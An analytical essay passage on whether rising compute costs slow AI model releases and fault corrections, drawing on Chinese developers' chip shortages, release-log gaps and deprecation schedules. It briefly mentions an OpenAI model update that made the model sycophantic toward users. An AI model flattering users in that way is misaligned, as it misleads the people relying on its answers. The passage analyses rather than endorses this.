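The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Since November 19, a United States rule has required licenses for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in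 foreign data centers.

Moonshot's position differs from the one that the interval formula describes. The formula assumes that a company can buy as much compute as it wants and decides how often a release is worth the price. A company with a fixed supply of chips has a simpler problem:

months between releases = GPU-hours per release ÷ GPU-hours available per month

Suppose a release takes 60 million GPU-hours and the developer has 10 million a month for it, so it can release a model every six months. If it loses half of its supply, the interval doubles to a year, however much harm the delay does. The third premise, that developers make corrections less often when each one costs more, is then true almost by definition, and the interval grows in proportion to the cost rather than to its square root. The numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning Moonshot's forecast is plausible if its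 releases are limited by compute and about half of the compute it can use is overseas.

The newspaper didn't name the people who made the forecast, and what they predict may not happen. Chinese developers also have an interest in how people perceive the effects of American restrictions, although it is hard to say in which direction. The forecast is about major releases, and a company that can't finish a new flagship on time can still use its compute to improve an older model.

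Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has done roughly that. According to The Business Times' sources, it planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' defenses against distillation, which make it harder to train a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. On November 23, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size.

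This kind of substitution could speed up some corrections and delay others. Users of the existing model get an update they might not otherwise have had, which could include fixes. But any fault that can be removed only in the new base model must now wait until 2027. The Business Times' account concerns capability and schedules, and gives no sign that either company was holding back a fix for a known fault.

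DeepSeek had the longest pause of the three developers in the table. After releasing V3.2 on December 1, 2025, it released no new text model until the V4 preview 144 days later. Scarce chips could explain this, but so could the work of designing and pretraining a new architecture. Once V4 was out, DeepSeek released four more updates or models in less than six months. One would expect a long pause before a new base model, followed by frequent retraining, even at a company with plenty of compute.

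The evidence from China therefore supports only the narrower claim that major releases can slow down when a developer runs short of compute. OpenAI and Google could also use more compute, but their supply has been growing quickly, and their releases have not become rarer.

### What release dates leave out

Release dates don't show how many faults each release corrects. Suppose a developer finds four faults a month and releases a model every month, but has the time and compute to correct only three. After a year, it has 12 known faults left to correct, even though the gap between releases has stayed the same.

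Outsiders can seldom detect this from developers' descriptions. For an update to GPT-4o in August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. Its API log lists new versions of the chat model in June, August and October 2026 without describing what changed. DeepSeek's entry for its October 2026 update lists eleven benchmark scores but no corrected faults.

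None of the release logs lists the faults that the company knows about but hasn't fixed, with the date it found each one. Any attempt to trace faults is therefore biased towards corrected ones, because developers are more likely to write about a problem after solving it. If a company had found ten serious faults in early 2026 and fixed only the three that were cheapest to fix, the published record might contain three prompt corrections and nothing else.

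A public list of faults would make the question much easier to answer if it gave the date the developer first confirmed each fault, how often the fault occurred, which model contained the fix, and how much training the fix took. Someone could then compare faults of similar severity and see whether those that required more RL went unfixed for longer. Software companies commonly keep such lists for bugs, but a list of ways to make a model misbehave could also help people who want to exploit those faults.

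After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It also admitted that its release notes had lacked detail, and promised to explain even small updates in future. If OpenAI made unlisted changes before then, the real gaps between updates in 2024 and early 2025 were shorter than the table shows. Some of the apparent increase in OpenAI's pace could therefore come from better record keeping.

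**How long people keep using old versions.** OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, half a year after it released GPT-5. It released o3 in April 2025 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for August 2026, so a fault in o3 could have affected some users for 16 months, however quickly its successors improved. Google switches its API customers to new models faster. It announced that from December 15, 2026, nine weeks after the release of Gemini 4 Argon, requests for Argon would automatically go to Carbon. This spreads corrections quickly, but it also exposes every customer to any new fault in Carbon, including those who had tested their products only with Argon.

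If developers time releases to keep up with each other, the cost of a correction may have little influence on release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's API on November 18, 2026, the same day that Google released Gemini 4 Neon. In July, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, Google introduced two cheaper models the week before DeepSeek's V4-Flash refresh, and OpenAI cut its prices the day before the refresh. Some of this is probably coincidence, since companies that release something every few weeks will often overlap.

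In that case, higher costs would affect which faults each release corrects. A developer with a fixed release date that can't afford to correct everything might choose the faults that take the least training to fix, or those that customers complain about most. Releases would continue every few weeks, but a fault that takes weeks of RL on long coding tasks to fix could remain through several of them.
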